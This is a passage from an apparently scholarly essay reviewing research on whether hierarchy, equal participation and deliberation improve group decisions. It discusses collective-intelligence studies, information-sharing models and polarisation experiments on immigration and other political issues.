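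The researchers tested the idea on 584 people in 146 teams of four. After a short warm-up task, one-third of the teams elected a leader for the rest of the session, one-third elected a leader knowing they could vote again later, and the rest had no leader. Each team spent 23 minutes on a set of varied tasks that measures collective intelligence, a team's general ability across different kinds of work. Everyone wore a microphone to record who spoke when.

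Teams with a secure leader coordinated their talk more, with members speaking in the same bursts and falling quiet together. They scored about half a standard deviation higher on this measure than the other teams and had fewer interruptions in which the original speaker gave up the floor. Teams whose leader could lose the position behaved much like teams with no leader.

Yet these differences were barely related to how well the teams did. The correlations with collective intelligence were −0.05 for a secure leader, 0.02 for an insecure one and 0.03 for no leader. Coordinated talk went with better performance only in teams with three or four women, and interruptions did so only in all-male teams. Both patterns were only just statistically significant (p = 0.048 and p = 0.035), so the findings need to be replicated before anyone uses them to design teams.

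The experiment gives no reason to expect that having a leader by itself harms a team's work, or that having a secure one improves it. But members chose their leaders after one short task, and the leaders held authority for less than two hours. If the leaders were no better at the work than their teammates, the teams had little to gain by following them.

Powerful people may also harm a group by keeping useful facts to themselves. Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg (2019), in *When those who know do share*, tested this in five experiments with 1,305 people. They gave participants roles with or without control over others, such as construction manager and construction worker. Participants then read about a treasure hidden by a monk. The clues were scattered among several people's letters, and participants decided which of their own clues to share. Some had the goal of solving the task as a group,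 while others had the goal of solving it individually or received no instruction about how to work.

The first three experiments, with 123 to 185 people each, largely supported the prediction that power makes people withhold information. The researchers then ran two larger, preregistered experiments, with 323 and 547 people. Across all five experiments, they found little or no evidence that power reduced sharing. A group goal increased sharing among people with and without power.

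This result rules out one suspected cause of harm but not others. The participants chose what to share in a written scenario, so nobody had to interrupt or contradict a superior. A powerful person may share information freely but talk so much that the others give up, as in the leader-power experiments whose data are now in doubt. The study also shows why the small samples in those experiments matter, since an effect that appeared in three modest studies faded in larger ones.

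### What hierarchy does on average

A single experiment can test only one kind of leader, so studies of many teams are a better guide to the usual effect of hierarchy. Greer, de Jong and colleagues (2018) combined 54 studies of 13,914 teams in *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and were slightly less viable, meaning less able to keep working together (−0.11).

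The effect on performance is very small. If half of all teams were steeply hierarchical and half of all teams performed well, a correlation of −0.08 would mean that about 46% of the hierarchical teams performed well, compared with 54% of the others. Many hierarchical teams therefore do better than many equal ones, and a steep hierarchy is a weak predictor of how a team will perform.

Greer and colleagues traced the harm to conditions that make conflict more likely. It was greater when a team's membership kept changing, when people could gain or lose rank, and when members differed in skills. The last finding does not necessarily contradict the claim that unequal influence helps groups whose members differ in ability, because researchers on teams usually use "skill differentiation" to mean that members have different specialities, not that some are better than others at the same job. In a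 team of specialists, a fixed ranking cannot adjust when the best person to follow changes with the question. A later correction recoded one of the studies and altered some of the figures for these conditions, so the exact sizes of these effects are less certain than the overall result.

Luo, Furuoka and Zuo (2025), in *Why and how power disparity harm team performance*, studied conflict in 62 teams from companies in China. Members rated how much power each colleague had, and three months later answered questions about the team's performance. Teams with larger power differences had more personal friction, which went with worse performance. They also had more disagreement about the work, which went with better performance, but the friction mattered more.

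Power differences did less harm when members agreed about who had influence. This fits the finding that contested hierarchies produce more interruptions, and it suggests that disputes over rank, not rank itself, cause some of the damage. However, members judged their own team's performance, and people in an unpleasant team may rate its work more harshly. The researchers also could not assign power at random, so failure may have led to both the friction and the domineering manager.

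### Unequal influence or misplaced influence?

In the experiments on pairs, partners with very different abilities lost accuracy by treating each other as equals, so unequal influence is not harmful in itself. On a task where everyone sees the same evidence and one person judges it much better, the group should give that person more influence. The harm on such a task comes from influence that does not match competence.

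Matching influence to competence is not enough for a good decision when members know different things. Even a director with perfect judgement could not tell that supplier A is better if each junior manager held back a fact in its favour, and a large gap in power gives people a reason to withhold information.

A hierarchy can also harm a group through conflict even if the right person is at the top, though the average effect is small. Studies of hierarchy cannot cleanly separate this harm from the harm of following the wrong person. Luo and colleagues measured who had power but not who was most able, and the leaders in Woolley and colleagues' teams were elected. A direct test would randomly choose either the best or the weakest judge in each team to lead, and separately vary the leader's authority.

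Unequal influence over the final decision is easier to defend than unequal influence over what the group hears. An experienced surgeon may be the right person to choose between two operations, but only after hearing from the nurse that the patient stopped taking a blood thinner last week.

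## Do groups decide better when everyone takes part?

Full participation seems likely to help a group, because members who know something the others don't can share it only by speaking up. The best-known evidence comes from research on collective intelligence, a group's general ability to do well on many kinds of task. In the experiment that introduced a measure of this ability, groups whose members took similar numbers of speaking turns scored higher. Later researchers have disputed both the measure and its link with speaking turns.

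### How researchers measure collective intelligence

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) applied factor analysis, a statistical technique used in intelligence testing, to groups. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have since used factor analysis to look for a few underlying scores, or factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests.

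In their first experiment, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed out a text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks. In a factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' results, and the next for only 18%.

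The figure of 43% sounds larger than it is. If k tasks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first factor's share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tasks each correlate at 0.28 with the others, the first factor explains (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%, of the total variation. If the tasks were unrelated, it would explain 20%, because each task makes up a fifth of the total. When the researchers used a method that counts only the variation tasks have in common, the first factor explained 31%.

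A group's collective intelligence score is a weighted sum of its results on a set of tasks, with more weight on tasks that correlate strongly with the others. The score correlated at 0.86 with the visual puzzles and 0.80 with typing, but only 0.42 with moral judgements and 0.38 with brainstorming. It also predicted how well a group would later play checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52.

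A second experiment, with 152 groups of two to five people, found a similar factor. Across both experiments, which had 699 participants, a group's collective intelligence was only weakly correlated with the average intelligence of its members (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures explain about 2% and 4% of the variation in collective intelligence.

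Three other characteristics had stronger links with the score. Groups tended to score higher if their members were better at judging people's mental states from photographs of their eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and if they included a larger proportion of women (0.23). Women did better on the eyes test, which seemed to explain most of the second link. The strongest correlation, −0.41, was with the variance in members' number of speaking turns, so groups tended to do worse when a few people dominated the conversation.

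Only some of the groups, probably a few dozen judging by the reported p-value, wore the badges that recorded speaking turns, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.1 and −0.6. When the researchers analysed the eyes test, the proportion of women and speaking turns together, only the eyes test remained statistically significant. They also did not control how people talked. Even turns may help a group, but a struggling group may also fall quiet and leave one person talking.

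### Disputes about the factor

In 2017, Credé and Howardson reanalysed data from six samples and concluded that a general factor explains little of how groups differ across tasks. Their criticism did not concern speaking turns, but if they are right, a correlation between speaking turns and collective intelligence may apply only to the tasks in the test.

Bates and Gupta reported three experiments in which members' average intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no significant link between speaking turns and performance. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies of collective intelligence. Woolley and her collaborators had succeeded in every attempt to reproduce the collective intelligence factor, while every attempt by independent researchers had partly or completely failed. Most studies also had too few groups to detect the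 correlations being tested.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) defended the factor in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, using data from 22 studies of 1,356 groups. The quality of a group's collaboration was the best predictor of its score, ahead of its members' individual skills. This does not settle the question about speaking turns, because a group can collaborate well while one member does most of the talking. Critics noted that all 22 studies came from the same research programme.

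Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, later reanalysed a data set of the same size and found a better fit with a model of three related abilities, which they called collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model describes what the scores consist of and gives no reason to expect that more even speaking turns would raise them.

The dispute about the factor matters less for participation than it may seem. Even if a group's score is only an average of its results on several unrelated tasks, researchers can still test whether groups whose members speak more equally score higher.

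### What happened to the link with speaking turns

Several later experiments measured both conversation and performance. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) gave 68 groups of four a set of tasks. Some groups met in person, while others communicated only by text. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) recorded 85 Australian students working on puzzles, vocabulary, brainstorming and memory questions. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) recorded pairs of students solving problems with definite answers.

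| Study | Year | Groups | Link between uneven talk and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues | 2010 | Some of 192 groups of 2 to 5 | Worse performance (−0.41) |
| Engel and colleagues, in person | 2014 | 32 groups of 4 | Worse performance (−0.30) |
| Engel and colleagues, online | 2014 | 36 groups of 4 | Worse performance (−0.41) |
| Rowe and colleagues | 2024 | 29 groups of 2 to 5 | No significant link (0.19) |
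| Blanchard and colleagues | 2025 | 105 pairs | No significant link |

Engel and colleagues also found that groups with more uneven talk did worse. Groups that talked more in total did better, as did groups with higher scores on the eyes test. Once the analysis included these two characteristics, the link with uneven talk was weaker and no longer significant.

The 2024 study had too few groups (29) to rule out a modest benefit from even turn-taking. The plausible range for the correlation, about −0.2 to 0.5, excludes the original −0.41, so the study is evidence against a link that strong. It is weaker evidence about the factor itself, because neither model fitted well by the usual standards, though two factors described the results better than one.

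Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measured evenness. The 2024 and 2025 studies both used the standard deviation of members' turn counts, which tends to increase with the length of a conversation. If one person takes 40 turns and a partner takes 20, the standard deviation is 14. If they talk for twice as long and take 80 and 40 turns, it is 28, although each person's share has not changed. Groups that talk more tend to do better, so this measure could hide a benefit of even participation.

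This also makes one finding about pairs harder to interpret. Blanchard and colleagues identified 33 pairs that did much better together than their members had done alone. These pairs took less even turns than the 57 lowest-scoring pairs, with average standard deviations of 99 and 58 respectively. The researchers suggest that the more knowledgeable partner took the lead, which would be sensible on problems with definite answers, but these pairs may simply have talked for longer.

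A small hidden-profile experiment, reported in *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams* (Rennie, Prieur and Platt, 2023), found a similar pattern. Sixteen members of a student medical club each took part in four video discussions, in changing groups of four. Ten of the 16 discussions ended with the correct choice, and speech was divided less evenly in these than in the other six. The successful groups did not share significantly more of the facts that only one member knew.

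The difference in speech was only just statistically significant, and the discussions were not independent because the same 16 people took part in all of them. The cause is also unclear. The people others later named as leaders had spoken earlier and more often than the rest, and had talked more about the correct option, but they may have talked more because they had worked out the answer. In online estimation groups, by contrast, Becker and colleagues found that talkative members were almost no more accurate than anyone else. Whether uneven talk helps or hurts probably depends on whether the person talking most has the best answer.

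Counting turns also doesn't show who responds to whom. If Ann and Ben alternate for three turns each, and then Cat and Dan do the same, all four have spoken equally often, but neither pair has answered the other. In *Discovering Where We Excel*, Haan, Riedl and Woolley (2022) therefore measured "inclusive turn-taking", in which different members speak in succession. They propose that it helps a team make better use of its members' skills, which is more specific than the claim that everyone should speak equally often.

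### Why members hold back

A member may stay silent out of deference to someone more senior or fear of them, but people also hold back in groups of equals. One reason is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working with others than when alone. Karau and Williams (1993) combined 78 studies in *Social Loafing* and found a moderate effect across many kinds of task. People loafed less when others could evaluate their individual contribution, when the task mattered to them, and when they thought their contribution was unique.

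Karau and Williams argued that people work hard when they expect their effort to affect an outcome they care about, and that they loaf in groups because this connection is often weak. Suppose a committee decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each member is independently right 60% of the time. Reading a long report would raise one member's chance of being right to 70%.

| People deciding | Gain in the chance of a right decision if one member reads the report |
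|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percentage points |
| 5 | 3.5 percentage points |
| 15 | 1.6 percentage points |

The gain from reading the report shrinks as the group grows because one vote changes the result only when the others are evenly split. This happens 35% of the time with four other members and 16% of the time with 14. Reading the report takes the same work in either group, so if every member reasons this way, nobody reads it.

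Discussion can give each member's effort more influence on the outcome, because a member who finds something important in the report can tell everyone else. But this depends on members knowing that they have something to add. In the example of the three managers, each has two facts about supplier A that the others lack. A manager who assumes that everyone received the same information has little reason to mention those facts.

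Loafing and silence are different problems, since a member may read the report and say nothing, or talk at length without having read it. Many experiments on loafing used simple tasks, such as clapping or listing ideas, so they are more useful for explaining why people prepare less for a meeting than for estimating how much decisions suffer as a result.

Time is also short in large groups. In an hour's meeting, five people could speak for 12 minutes each, but 15 people would have only four minutes each. In practice a few people take most of the time. In 1952, the sociologists Stephan and Mishler found that they could describe participation in student discussions by ranking members from most to least talkative. Each person's contribution was roughly a fixed fraction of that of the person ranked just above. If this fraction were 65% in groups of every size, the shares would be:

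| Group size | Equal share | Most talkative member | Least talkative member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 48% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 7% |
| 8 | 13% | 36% | 2% |

In a group of three, the most talkative person takes about one and a half times an equal share of the speaking time. In a group of eight, that person takes almost three times an equal share, and the quietest speaks for about one minute in an hour. The fraction is the same in every row, so the multiple rises because the extra people join the quiet end of the group, not because the most talkative member is more domineering.

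Gender can also affect who speaks, and its effect depends on how the group decides. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) had 94 groups discuss how to distribute income, varying the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Women generally spoke less than men, but the gap disappeared when groups with few women had to be unanimous and when groups with many women decided by majority.

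A likely explanation is that both situations give women's views more weight in the result. Under majority rule, four men can outvote one woman without hearing from her, but under a unanimity rule they need her agreement. When women are the majority, they can decide the vote themselves. The experiment shows how a group's rules affect who speaks, but not whether more equal participation leads to better decisions, because the question had no correct answer.

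The effect of gender on performance is less consistent. The proportion of women was positively linked to collective intelligence in the original experiments and in the analysis by Riedl and colleagues. The link was not significant in the 2024 study, and all-female pairs scored lower than all-male pairs in the experiment by Blanchard and colleagues. The best-supported explanation is that women on average read other people's emotions better, and that this skill helps groups. Adding a woman to a group will therefore not necessarily improve its decisions, particularly if the other members do not listen to her.

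### A model of sharing and listening

Equal speaking time may be the wrong aim if what matters is which facts a group hears. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2022) models this mathematically. Group members choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each starts with some evidence, which can be facts or arguments. Each piece of evidence favours one option with a certain strength. Members add up their evidence, and the group decides by majority vote.

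A vote without discussion can waste the group's evidence in three ways:

- It counts widely known evidence too often, because that evidence affects many votes.
- It gives a member with strong evidence the same single vote as a member with weak evidence.
- It misses evidence that is informative only in combination. One manager may know that a supplier ships everything by sea, and another that the port will close in March.

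During discussion, each member mentions each piece of evidence they hold with some probability, the sharing probability. Each member who lacks a mentioned piece then takes it in with another probability, the absorbing probability. After discussion, members add up their evidence again and vote.

Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the process with three people and three pieces of evidence. The pieces have strengths of −2, +1 and +3, where positive numbers favour the correct option. They sum to +2, so a group that used all the evidence would choose correctly.

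| | Evidence before discussion | Total | Evidence after discussion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | First | −2 | First and second | −1 |
| Person 2 | First and second | −1 | All three | +2 |
| Person 3 | Third | +3 | Second and third | +4 |

Before the discussion, the wrong option wins by two votes to one because the misleading first piece affects two people. After the discussion, the correct option wins by two to one, even though Person 1 doesn't change sides and only Person 2 has heard everything.

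In the main version of the model, each piece of evidence favours the correct option on average but contains random error. In most of the simulations, the average strength is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so a single piece favours the correct option 69% of the time. The total of five independent pieces averages 5, with a standard deviation of 2 × √5, or about 4.5, so it favours the correct option 87% of the time. Discussing those five pieces cannot make the group more accurate than that.

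Discussion improved the group's accuracy in many simulations but reduced it in others, such as when people rarely mentioned what they knew. If nine people each start with a one-in-five chance of holding each of five pieces of information, the group together holds 4.3 of them on average.

| Chance that members mention a piece they hold | Average number of pieces mentioned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 |
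| 50% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 4.2 |

In the first row, the group typically hears only one piece of evidence or none. If everyone takes that piece into account, it influences all nine votes, including those of people who had no other evidence. If it is misleading, it can overturn a correct majority. A short discussion dominated by one vivid story could therefore be worse than no discussion.

Discussion could also make a group less accurate when members mentioned some evidence far more readily than other evidence, when they absorbed some more readily than the rest, or when one person shared everything and the others shared nothing. In every case, the harm came from giving too much weight to evidence that had spread widely.

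Discussion could also do harm when each member started with one piece of information that nobody else had. Nine such people, each right 69% of the time, would reach the right answer by majority vote 89% of the time without discussion. Knowing all nine pieces would raise this only to 93%, so a discussion that spread some pieces and not others could improve accuracy only slightly and could reduce it by more.

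Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that deliberation should be "participatory" and "even". It is participatory if every member shares a substantial part of what they know, for instance more than half. It is even if members share and absorb all pieces of evidence with the same readiness, whatever their source. Deliberation need not be "equal", with everyone sharing and absorbing at the same rate. One member can be a better speaker or listener than another without harming the result, as long as everyone contributes enough.

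In this sense, someone who knows one relevant fact and states it in ten seconds has participated more fully than someone who knows ten and spends half an hour on two of them. Participation is uneven among the managers choosing between suppliers, because the facts for B come up more often than the facts for A. It is also uneven in Bauer and Haret's model, where only the members who disagree with the majority disclose what they know.

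In the model, the group's success also depends on how well members listen. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that a very large group will do as well as its total evidence allows if each member has a good enough chance of holding or absorbing every piece. With five pieces, the condition guarantees that more than half of the members end up with all of them, so those members decide the vote. Suppose again that people start with a one-in-five chance of holding each piece. If they absorb 85% of what they hear, about 53% of them will finish with all five. If they absorb 80%, only 42% will, and the guarantee no longer applies, though the group may still do well.

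The recommendation is a conjecture based mainly on simulations of nine people and five pieces of evidence. In the main model, people correctly judge how strong each piece is, but real group members often discount facts that conflict with their first preference. A real group could therefore share everything evenly and still choose badly. The model is useful because it separates features of a discussion that people often treat as one.

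### Time, attention and information

"Everyone takes part" can mean that all members speak equally long, that they all pay attention to one another, or that the group hears everything relevant that its members know. Three versions of the managers' meeting show the difference. In each, the managers have an hour and, as before, there are six facts in favor of supplier A and four in favor of supplier B.

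| Meeting | Each manager's facts for A | Facts for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each manager speaks for 20 minutes about B's strengths | 2 | 4 | B |
| One manager speaks for 50 minutes, but all ten facts come up and everyone takes them in | 6 | 4 | A |
| All ten facts come up, but each manager takes in only half of the new ones | 4 | 4 | Tie |

Equal speaking time has the weakest support of the three. The original correlation was fairly strong, but it came from a subset of the groups, and researchers outside the original team have not reproduced it. In the experiment by Rennie and colleagues, the successful groups shared speaking time less evenly. None of these experiments assigned groups to talk evenly or unevenly, so they cannot show whether equal time improves or worsens decisions.

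The evidence for attention is better, but indirect, because it comes from tests of recognising emotions, which don't measure whether people listen to reasons. Someone who notices that a colleague looks doubtful can still ask what is wrong. Scores on the eyes test or another such test were positively related to performance in all of these studies of collective intelligence that measured them, including among pairs. The correlation in the 2024 study was not significant, but this may be because there were few groups, since at 0.27 it was almost the same as the original 0.26.

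The evidence is strongest for making sure that the group hears the relevant information. The reviews by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch and by Lu and colleagues both found that groups that shared more unique information tended to get better results. The model explains why sharing should help, and the experiments that divided facts among members show how badly groups can do when those facts stay hidden. The experiment by Rennie and colleagues is an exception, but it had only 16 discussions and could easily have missed a difference in information sharing.

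Hearing from every member matters most when members know different things, but even then they do not all need to speak for the same amount of time.

Equal speaking time may still be worthwhile for other reasons. In the 2024 study, members felt less attached to their group in groups where talk was more uneven (a correlation of −0.57), though these groups performed no worse. That could matter when the same people must carry out the decision, since, as Maier argued, people work harder on a plan they helped make.

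## Do the same conditions matter when the question is political?

When citizens discuss how many immigrants their country should admit, researchers can't check the group's conclusion against a correct answer, as they can with a logic puzzle. Shared norms of reasoning, small differences in power and full participation might still improve such a discussion, but researchers first have to decide what would count as an improvement.

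### Better without an answer key

Researchers often measure knowledge instead of accuracy. In a Deliberative Poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. Organisers survey participants before and after. As Estlund and Landemore (2018) note in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, better informed people are more likely, though not guaranteed, to be right.

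In *Collective Intelligence*, Cappella, Zhang and Price (2017) describe a measure called argument repertoire, which counts the relevant reasons people can give for their own opinion and the reasons they think others might have for the opposite one. Scores rise after substantive discussion, but they don't reflect whether the reasons are accurate. Cappella and colleagues also suggest comparing a group's conclusion with the combined opinion of experts. That could work for judging whether a tax would reduce pollution, but less well for judging whether the reduction would be worth the cost.

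Consistency is another possible sign of quality, on the theory that people who have thought an issue through hold views that fit together. *Political Deliberation* (Myers and Mendelberg, 2013) reports mixed evidence. Participants in one series of American forums became modestly more consistent in their liberal or conservative views, while results from five British Deliberative Polls were uneven. But a person can have good reasons to be liberal on one issue and conservative on another.

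Some theorists ask whether discussion moves people closer to the opinion they would hold with unlimited information and time to think. Nobody can observe that opinion, but researchers can check whether people still hold their new view weeks later. If they have dropped it, they may only have gone along with the group.

Opinion change alone is a poor measure of whether discussion helped. Myers and Mendelberg point out that manipulation can also change minds, and that a group may learn a great deal and find that its original view was right.

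### Habermas's conditions

The three conditions closely resemble those of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He imagined an ideal discussion in which participants raise and answer every argument, and only the "unforced force of the better argument" sways them.

According to Myers and Mendelberg, most theorists of deliberative democracy, many of whom draw on Habermas, now require participants to offer reasons that others might be able to accept and to consider opposing views with an open mind. These are shared norms of reasoning. The theorists also require that nobody use force, deception or manipulation, which limits the effects of power. Everyone affected by the decision should be able to speak and receive a fair hearing, which is a strong version of full participation.

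Many of these theorists think the conditions make a decision legitimate as well as helping a group reach accurate answers. If a committee of experts wrote an excellent immigration law in secret, the theorists could still object that the people bound by it had no chance to answer the arguments for it. Evidence that a secret committee decides well would not address this objection.

### The epistemic case for discussion

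Other theorists, known as epistemic democrats, also claim that open discussion tends to produce better decisions. Estlund and Landemore, who have both defended this view, explain the arguments for it. Combined with the work of Mercier and Landemore on reasoning, they amount to five premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on who made them.
2. People reason better when they argue with others than when they think alone.
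3. Discussion can therefore weed out bad arguments and combine partial insights.
4. Groups whose members think in different ways can solve problems better than groups of the ablest individuals.
5. Nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking a political problem will require, so the best way to get enough variety is to include everyone on equal terms.

If all five hold, an open and equal discussion should do better than rule by a few.

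Critics of the first premise say that political questions have no right answers. Estlund and Landemore reply that, if this were true in general, there would be no right answer to whether a society ought to wage wars of conquest. Most people reject that conclusion. But someone can accept that some decisions are plainly wrong and still doubt that there is a best level of income tax.

The second premise relies on Mercier's argumentative theory. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer have questioned whether arguing with others matters much in practice. They argued that people in the public forums they observed changed their minds while reading and thinking about the briefing material, not while talking. Experiments on logic puzzles support Mercier, because thinking alone rarely helped, but those puzzles have answers that can be shown to be correct.

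Estlund and Landemore illustrate the third premise with the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury gradually finds the flaws in a murder case. One juror shows that the supposedly unusual knife is easy to buy. Another grew up in a violent slum and knows how people handle a switchblade. The jurors also infer from marks on a witness's nose that she normally wears glasses. The film shows how people with different experience could build an argument together, but it is fiction, and the jurors are deciding a question of fact.

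The fourth premise comes from a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which states that under certain conditions a random group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best ones. Estlund and Landemore explain it with climbers on a rugged landscape. Similar climbers get stuck on the same minor peak, but in a varied group someone is likely to see a way to higher ground. This works only if the climbers agree on which peak is higher. Estlund and Landemore acknowledge that differences in fundamental values would harm the group's efforts, and political disputes often involve such differences.

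The fifth premise, Landemore's own contribution, is that larger and more inclusive assemblies tend to contain more ways of thinking, and that a random sample is the next best choice when including everyone is impossible. Burgman and colleagues found that experts' reputations barely predicted their accuracy, which gives this premise some support. The premise is weaker on technical questions, such as the design of a bridge, where it is clear whose knowledge the group needs.

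Estlund makes the more modest claim that democratic decisions need only be better than random. If only fairness mattered, a town could decide by flipping a coin, since that gives nobody more power than anyone else. Most people would find this absurd, so they must expect a procedure to have some tendency to choose well. On this view, discussion need not beat the best expert as long as it is fair and reasonably reliable. The evidence on groups supports this claim much better than the claim that the many outperform any few.

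### Talking among the like-minded

The best-known objection to the argument that discussion improves judgement is group polarisation, in which like-minded members become more extreme as they talk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that polarisation often makes discussion worse than combining people's existing judgements. Sunstein (2000) links polarisation to the problem of hidden profiles and says that members become reluctant to mention facts that contradict an emerging consensus.

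Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested this with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative city, discussed the same issues in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives more conservative. An earlier working paper on the experiment adds that members of each group came to agree more with one another, while the views of participants from the two cities moved further apart.

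People are sometimes right to become more extreme after a discussion. Suppose three residents have each noticed a different sign that a bridge is unsafe, and each sign is twice as likely to appear on an unsafe bridge as on a safe one. If the residents began with even odds, each is now 67% sure that the bridge is unsafe. When they tell one another what they saw, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 to 1, and all three should be 89% sure. But if all three had read the same newspaper report, they would have the same single sign, and talking should leave them at 67%. Like-minded people who follow the same news may be closer to this case.

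The Colorado result still counts against discussion as a way of finding the truth. On factual matters, such as the causes of global warming, two cities cannot both become more accurate by moving in opposite directions. But every group was like-minded, so the experiment could not show what a mixed group would have done.

Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), in *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?*, compared like-minded and mixed groups in Finland. They surveyed a random sample of adults about immigration, excluded people with moderate views, and assigned volunteers to groups of about eight. Some groups had only people with permissive views, some had only people with restrictive views, and the mixed groups had four of each. Every group had a trained moderator and written rules about respecting other opinions, justifying one's own and staying open to other points of view. The moderator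 stepped in if someone dominated the discussion, withdrew from it or became disrespectful.

The conference paper *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013) gives average scores on a scale from 0 (most opposed to immigration) to 14 (most in favour). A control group answered the surveys but did not meet.

| Participants | Before | After | Change | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | 6.15 |
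| Restrictive, mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | 6.32 |
| Restrictive, no discussion | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 | not reported |
| Permissive, like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | 10.60 |
| Permissive, mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | 10.04 |
| Permissive, no discussion | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 | not reported |

Participants with restrictive views became more permissive even when they talked only to one another, which is the opposite of polarisation. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that rules and moderation can reduce the harm of discussion among like-minded people.

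The control group complicates this conclusion, because both halves of it moved about half a point towards the middle without any discussion. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that the surveys prompted people to reflect. Another possible cause is that people chosen for unusually strong answers tend to give slightly milder ones the next time. In either case, subtracting the control group's change gives a fairer estimate of the effect of discussion. After this adjustment, the restrictive like-minded groups moved only 0.17 points towards permissiveness, which is close to zero, while the permissive like-minded groups moved 0.80 points further from the middle than they would have without discussion. By this rough calculation, there was some polarisation, but it was small on a 14-point scale and affected only one side.

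The effect of the mixed groups remains after the correction. Restrictive participants in these groups moved 1.3 points more than the control group, and they still held their new views three weeks later. By then, 18 of the 44 had crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who felt that others had interrupted or dominated the discussion moved less, as one would expect if unequal treatment makes people less open to persuasion.

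All the significant changes among people who talked were towards more permissive views. Whether this counts as improvement depends partly on one's values. Someone who favours tolerance may see prejudice giving way to better arguments, while someone who favours restriction may suspect social pressure. The follow-up makes it less likely that a passing wish to please explains the changes, but it cannot show which interpretation is right.

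Participants also became more knowledgeable, but mainly because of the briefing. On average, they answered 43% of the questions about immigration correctly before the briefing and 63% at the end of the day, with similar gains in like-minded and mixed groups. They improved on the questions the briefing had covered. This fits Goodin and Niemeyer's suspicion that reading and listening to experts cause some of the effects people attribute to discussion.

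All the Finnish groups had rules, so the experiment could not isolate their effect. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2017), Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund tested the rules by introducing norms of deliberation into like-minded discussions. Estlund and Landemore cite the result as evidence that such norms can reverse polarisation. In *Samtal om svenskan* (2018), Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues studied like-minded groups discussing the Swedish language in Finland, and also concluded that rules combined with moderation counteract polarisation. These experiments are better evidence for shared norms than the comparison of like-minded and mixed groups, although a moderator who enforces rules also affects who speaks and for how long.

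Defenders of deliberation have also replied to Sunstein that the groups in polarisation experiments were not really deliberating, because nobody had to answer an opposing argument. But the same reply could be used to deny that any discussion with a bad outcome was deliberation. Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying the rules of discussion in advance and testing their effect.

Not everyone accepts that moderation is good and polarisation bad. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found that in a Finnish discussion of immigration, participants who became more extreme had much the same social, cognitive and emotional profiles as those who became more moderate. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, a pattern that the usual measures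 of polarisation may miss.

### Biases that everyone shares

A different objection applies even to groups whose members disagree. Egler (2022) argues in *Can We Talk It Out?* that discussion systematically fails to correct certain implicit biases, which are stereotypes and prejudices that people rely on without intending to.

Suppose the members of a scholarship committee all expect less of applicants with a particular accent. If one member misreads an exam result, another can correct the mistake. But if everyone thinks an applicant seemed "not quite ready", nobody has a reason to ask why. They may even become more confident after hearing that the others had the same impression.

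A silent vote would not correct the bias either, but Egler argues that the epistemic case for discussion requires it to do better than alternatives such as majority voting, and that in these cases it does not. Egler accepts that researchers dispute much of the work on implicit bias, and makes the argument conditional on that work surviving the criticism.

Epistemic democrats can reply that a more inclusive group is more likely to contain someone who does not share the bias. The Finnish experiment offers some support. Participants with restrictive views moved about 0.8 points further towards permissiveness if their group included an immigrant. But this result involved only 28 people, and some of them may not have wanted to seem hostile. A member without the bias can also correct it only if the others listen. If the bias is about people like that member, the others may discount what the member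 says, as listeners do with people of lower rank.

### Do advantaged members dominate?

Critics of deliberative democracy also worry that richer, better educated or male participants will pull everyone else towards their views. Political scientists tested for this in 21 Deliberative Polls in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. The 5,736 participants discussed 139 policy issues in 372 small groups, giving 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue.

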